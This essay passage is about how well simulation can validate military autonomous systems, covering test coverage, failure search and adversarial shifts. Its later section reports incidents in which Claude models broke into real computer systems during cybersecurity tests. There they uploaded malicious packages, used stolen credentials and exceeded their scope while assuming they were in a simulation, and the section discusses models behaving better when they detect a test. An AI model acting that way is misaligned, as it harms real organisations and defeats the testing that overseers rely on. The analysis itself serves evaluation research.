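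This test needs more data when the simulator is poor, but its guarantee is no weaker. The method also divides the permitted risk of error among all future updates, starting from shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The total risk therefore stays within its limit however often the developers retrain.

The guarantee assumes that the first controller was safe and that the environment stays the same. The new controller must also act similarly enough to the old one for the recordings to be informative. Recordings from years of peacetime driving could support an update to the truck's braking, but they contain no information about how the truck would behave under fire.

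### What test coverage counts

All these estimates depend on which conditions the tests include. Suppose the truck's simulator has ten factors, such as light, rain, road surface and the person's clothing, with five levels each. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A million random trials would cover just under a tenth of them.

Testing every pair of values takes far fewer trials than testing every combination. With ten factors of five values each, there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 pairs of values for each, or 1,125 pairs. Each trial covers 45 pairs at once, so a program can test them all in a few dozen trials. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) supports this approach with studies in which testing combinations of two to four factors could find more than 90 per cent of software failures. It also warns that a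 fault may appear only when more factors combine. The 90 per cent figure could be too high for neural networks, whose outputs may depend on many small influences at once.

On its page *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, the US standards institute NIST recommends measuring input coverage to show that a test environment includes the conditions a system may meet. Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, but this is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input. NIST therefore suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested adequately.

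Large test programmes can still leave gaps. According to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft left about 6 per cent of the pairs of conditions untested. Engineers must also divide continuous quantities into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. If they test the truck at 20 and 30 kilometres per hour, they may miss a fault that occurs only around 24. And if the truck passes the only trial that covers a pair, its failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 95 per cent.

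Coverage calculations leave out any factor missing from the simulator, and the army cannot measure the resulting gap until it identifies that factor. For example, tests might cover all 1,125 pairs of levels among ten modelled factors but omit mud on the camera. Adding mud as an eleventh factor with five levels would raise the total to 1,375 pairs. The same tests, all run with a clean lens, would cover 1,175 of those pairs, or 85 per cent, and at most 20 per cent of the combinations of all eleven factors.

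### Searching for failures

A program can search for the conditions in which the component fails instead of covering all conditions evenly. It records how close the simulated truck came to the person in each run, then tests more conditions like those that produced near misses. The failures it finds are candidates for field trials.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an early test of whether such failures recur in reality. The researchers simulated a driverless car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

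The team then repeated seven of the tests on a real track with a dummy, for a total of 23 runs. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation, and the car was unsafe in five of their eight track runs, including one collision. The other five tests had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe too. In the remaining run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

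The search saved a lot of work. If the track had the same 2 per cent failure rate as the simulator, random track tests would have produced about one unsafe run in 50. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to complete about 25 runs.

When a simulated failure recurs on the track, the real collision proves that the car can collide in that way. The quality of the simulator no longer matters, since the team used it only to decide where to look. A simulated pass is weaker evidence that the car is safe, because that claim also covers conditions nobody has tried on the track. Even if all the runs were independent, the 14 safe runs out of 15 would leave an upper limit of about 28 per cent on the failure rate. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee real behaviour.

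The share of failures in such a search does not measure how often the component would fail on the road either. The five failures in eight came from conditions the team had chosen because they were dangerous, and a road has many ordinary encounters for each dangerous one. If a search finds no failures, the component may be safe, the search may be weak, or the simulator may leave out a hazard such as mud.

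Some simulated failures come from errors in the simulator. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) searches existing recordings for real scenes that match a simulated failure, then checks whether the component fails on those scenes too. This is much cheaper than a track test if matching recordings exist. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all of them.

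It is sensible to start by investigating failures that appear in all three simulators, but a failure's absence from some of them is a poor reason to dismiss it. If only one simulator models glare from a low sun, a failure caused by glare will appear only in that one, and it may well be real.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

A failure rate is an average over a mixture of conditions, and an enemy can change the mixture. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles without camouflage nets and 40 per cent of vehicles with them. If 5 per cent of the vehicles in a test have nets, the detector misses about 3 per cent overall. If the enemy then notices the weakness and puts nets on 80 per cent of its vehicles, the same detector misses about 32 per cent.

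The earlier test was correct for its own mixture, but the statistical limit stops applying when the mixture changes. More trials of the old mixture would not have helped. Reporting results with and without nets separately would have warned the buyer, provided the testers had thought of nets.

An enemy also searches for failures, using the real component in the field. Almost any test would miss a weakness that appears in one in a million random encounters, but an enemy who finds it once can recreate it every day. Simulation gives the defender some advantage, because a team can spend months looking for ways to fool the component before the enemy sees it. When the enemy changes tactics, engineers can simulate the new tactic overnight, but they still need field data to check that the simulation is accurate.

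### Components that take a setting for a test

Most of the components discussed so far may respond differently to simulated and real data, as the sonar network in the Thales and Faculty study did, but they cannot reason about whether they are being tested. Agents based on large language models raise a further problem because they can reason in words about whether their surroundings are real and change their behaviour accordingly.

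In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident and made the surroundings look more real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence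 was unambiguous.

Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

The result has two possible interpretations. The newer models might behave well whenever the consequences are real, in which case the test overstates the danger. Or they might mistake a real network for a simulated one, as Claude Mythos 5 had, and cause the same harm there. The simulated runs cannot show which is true, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It adds that the rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than in a fixed test, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke it.

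Anthropic also suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. This is only a hypothesis, but it matters for military agents that train almost entirely in simulators. A planning agent that had learned to treat casualties as part of a game might keep doing so when connected to a real headquarters.

The opposite error, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in service, would be harder to detect. Anthropic lists this as a possible problem with more capable models. The disagreement rate could then be high even though every simulated trial showed no problems. Trials on a military range might not reveal the error either, since a range also looks like a test.

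Researchers can look for such effects by changing one cue at a time. When Anthropic replayed the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, evidence that the target was a real business made little difference to how often the model acted against it. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent of replays. The model had recognised the company as real but assumed it had permission to attack, so a more realistic simulation alone would not have solved the problem.

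Tests can have real consequences even when testers provide internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test, affecting real people and organisations.

### The case for relying on simulation

A supporter of simulation could reply that this standard of proof is unrealistic. No army can stage 3,000 ambushes, and the ones it does stage use friendly soldiers and harmless weapons. Field trials also differ from war, so requiring them may only replace one imperfect simulation with another that is smaller and more expensive. For a missile attack or a mid-air collision, simulation is often the only practical source of evidence.

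This is a good argument for simulating such events, but it does not make the resulting failure rate accurate. An army can use the simulation to reject a component that fails often, compare two versions or find conditions to avoid. If it has to decide whether the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, it may have to accept that the answer is unknown.

A better reply is that the 3 per cent limit on disagreement after 100 clean pairs assumes the army knows nothing else about its simulator. Engineers understand the physics of braking well and can measure tyres, road surfaces and reaction times separately. If a simulator predicts all of these accurately, it would be unreasonable to treat a 3 per cent disagreement rate as likely just because the paired trials cannot exclude it.

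That reasoning works best for the parts of the system that follow known equations. The 2020 track tests used a detailed digital copy of the site, yet one supposedly safe test ended in a near miss. The researchers attributed it to the car's planning software, which in such cases switched between giving way and driving on. An accurate tyre model would not have prevented that. An army can rely on physics to predict the truck's stopping distance, but it needs separate evidence that the learned component will decide to brake.

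Supporters can also point out that armies don't demand such proof from people. A new driver starts work after a short course and a few test drives, with no evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But instructors have long experience of how people drive, and each driver has different bad habits. 500 trucks running the same software may all start failing on the first wet morning if mud on the camera makes the software miss pedestrians.
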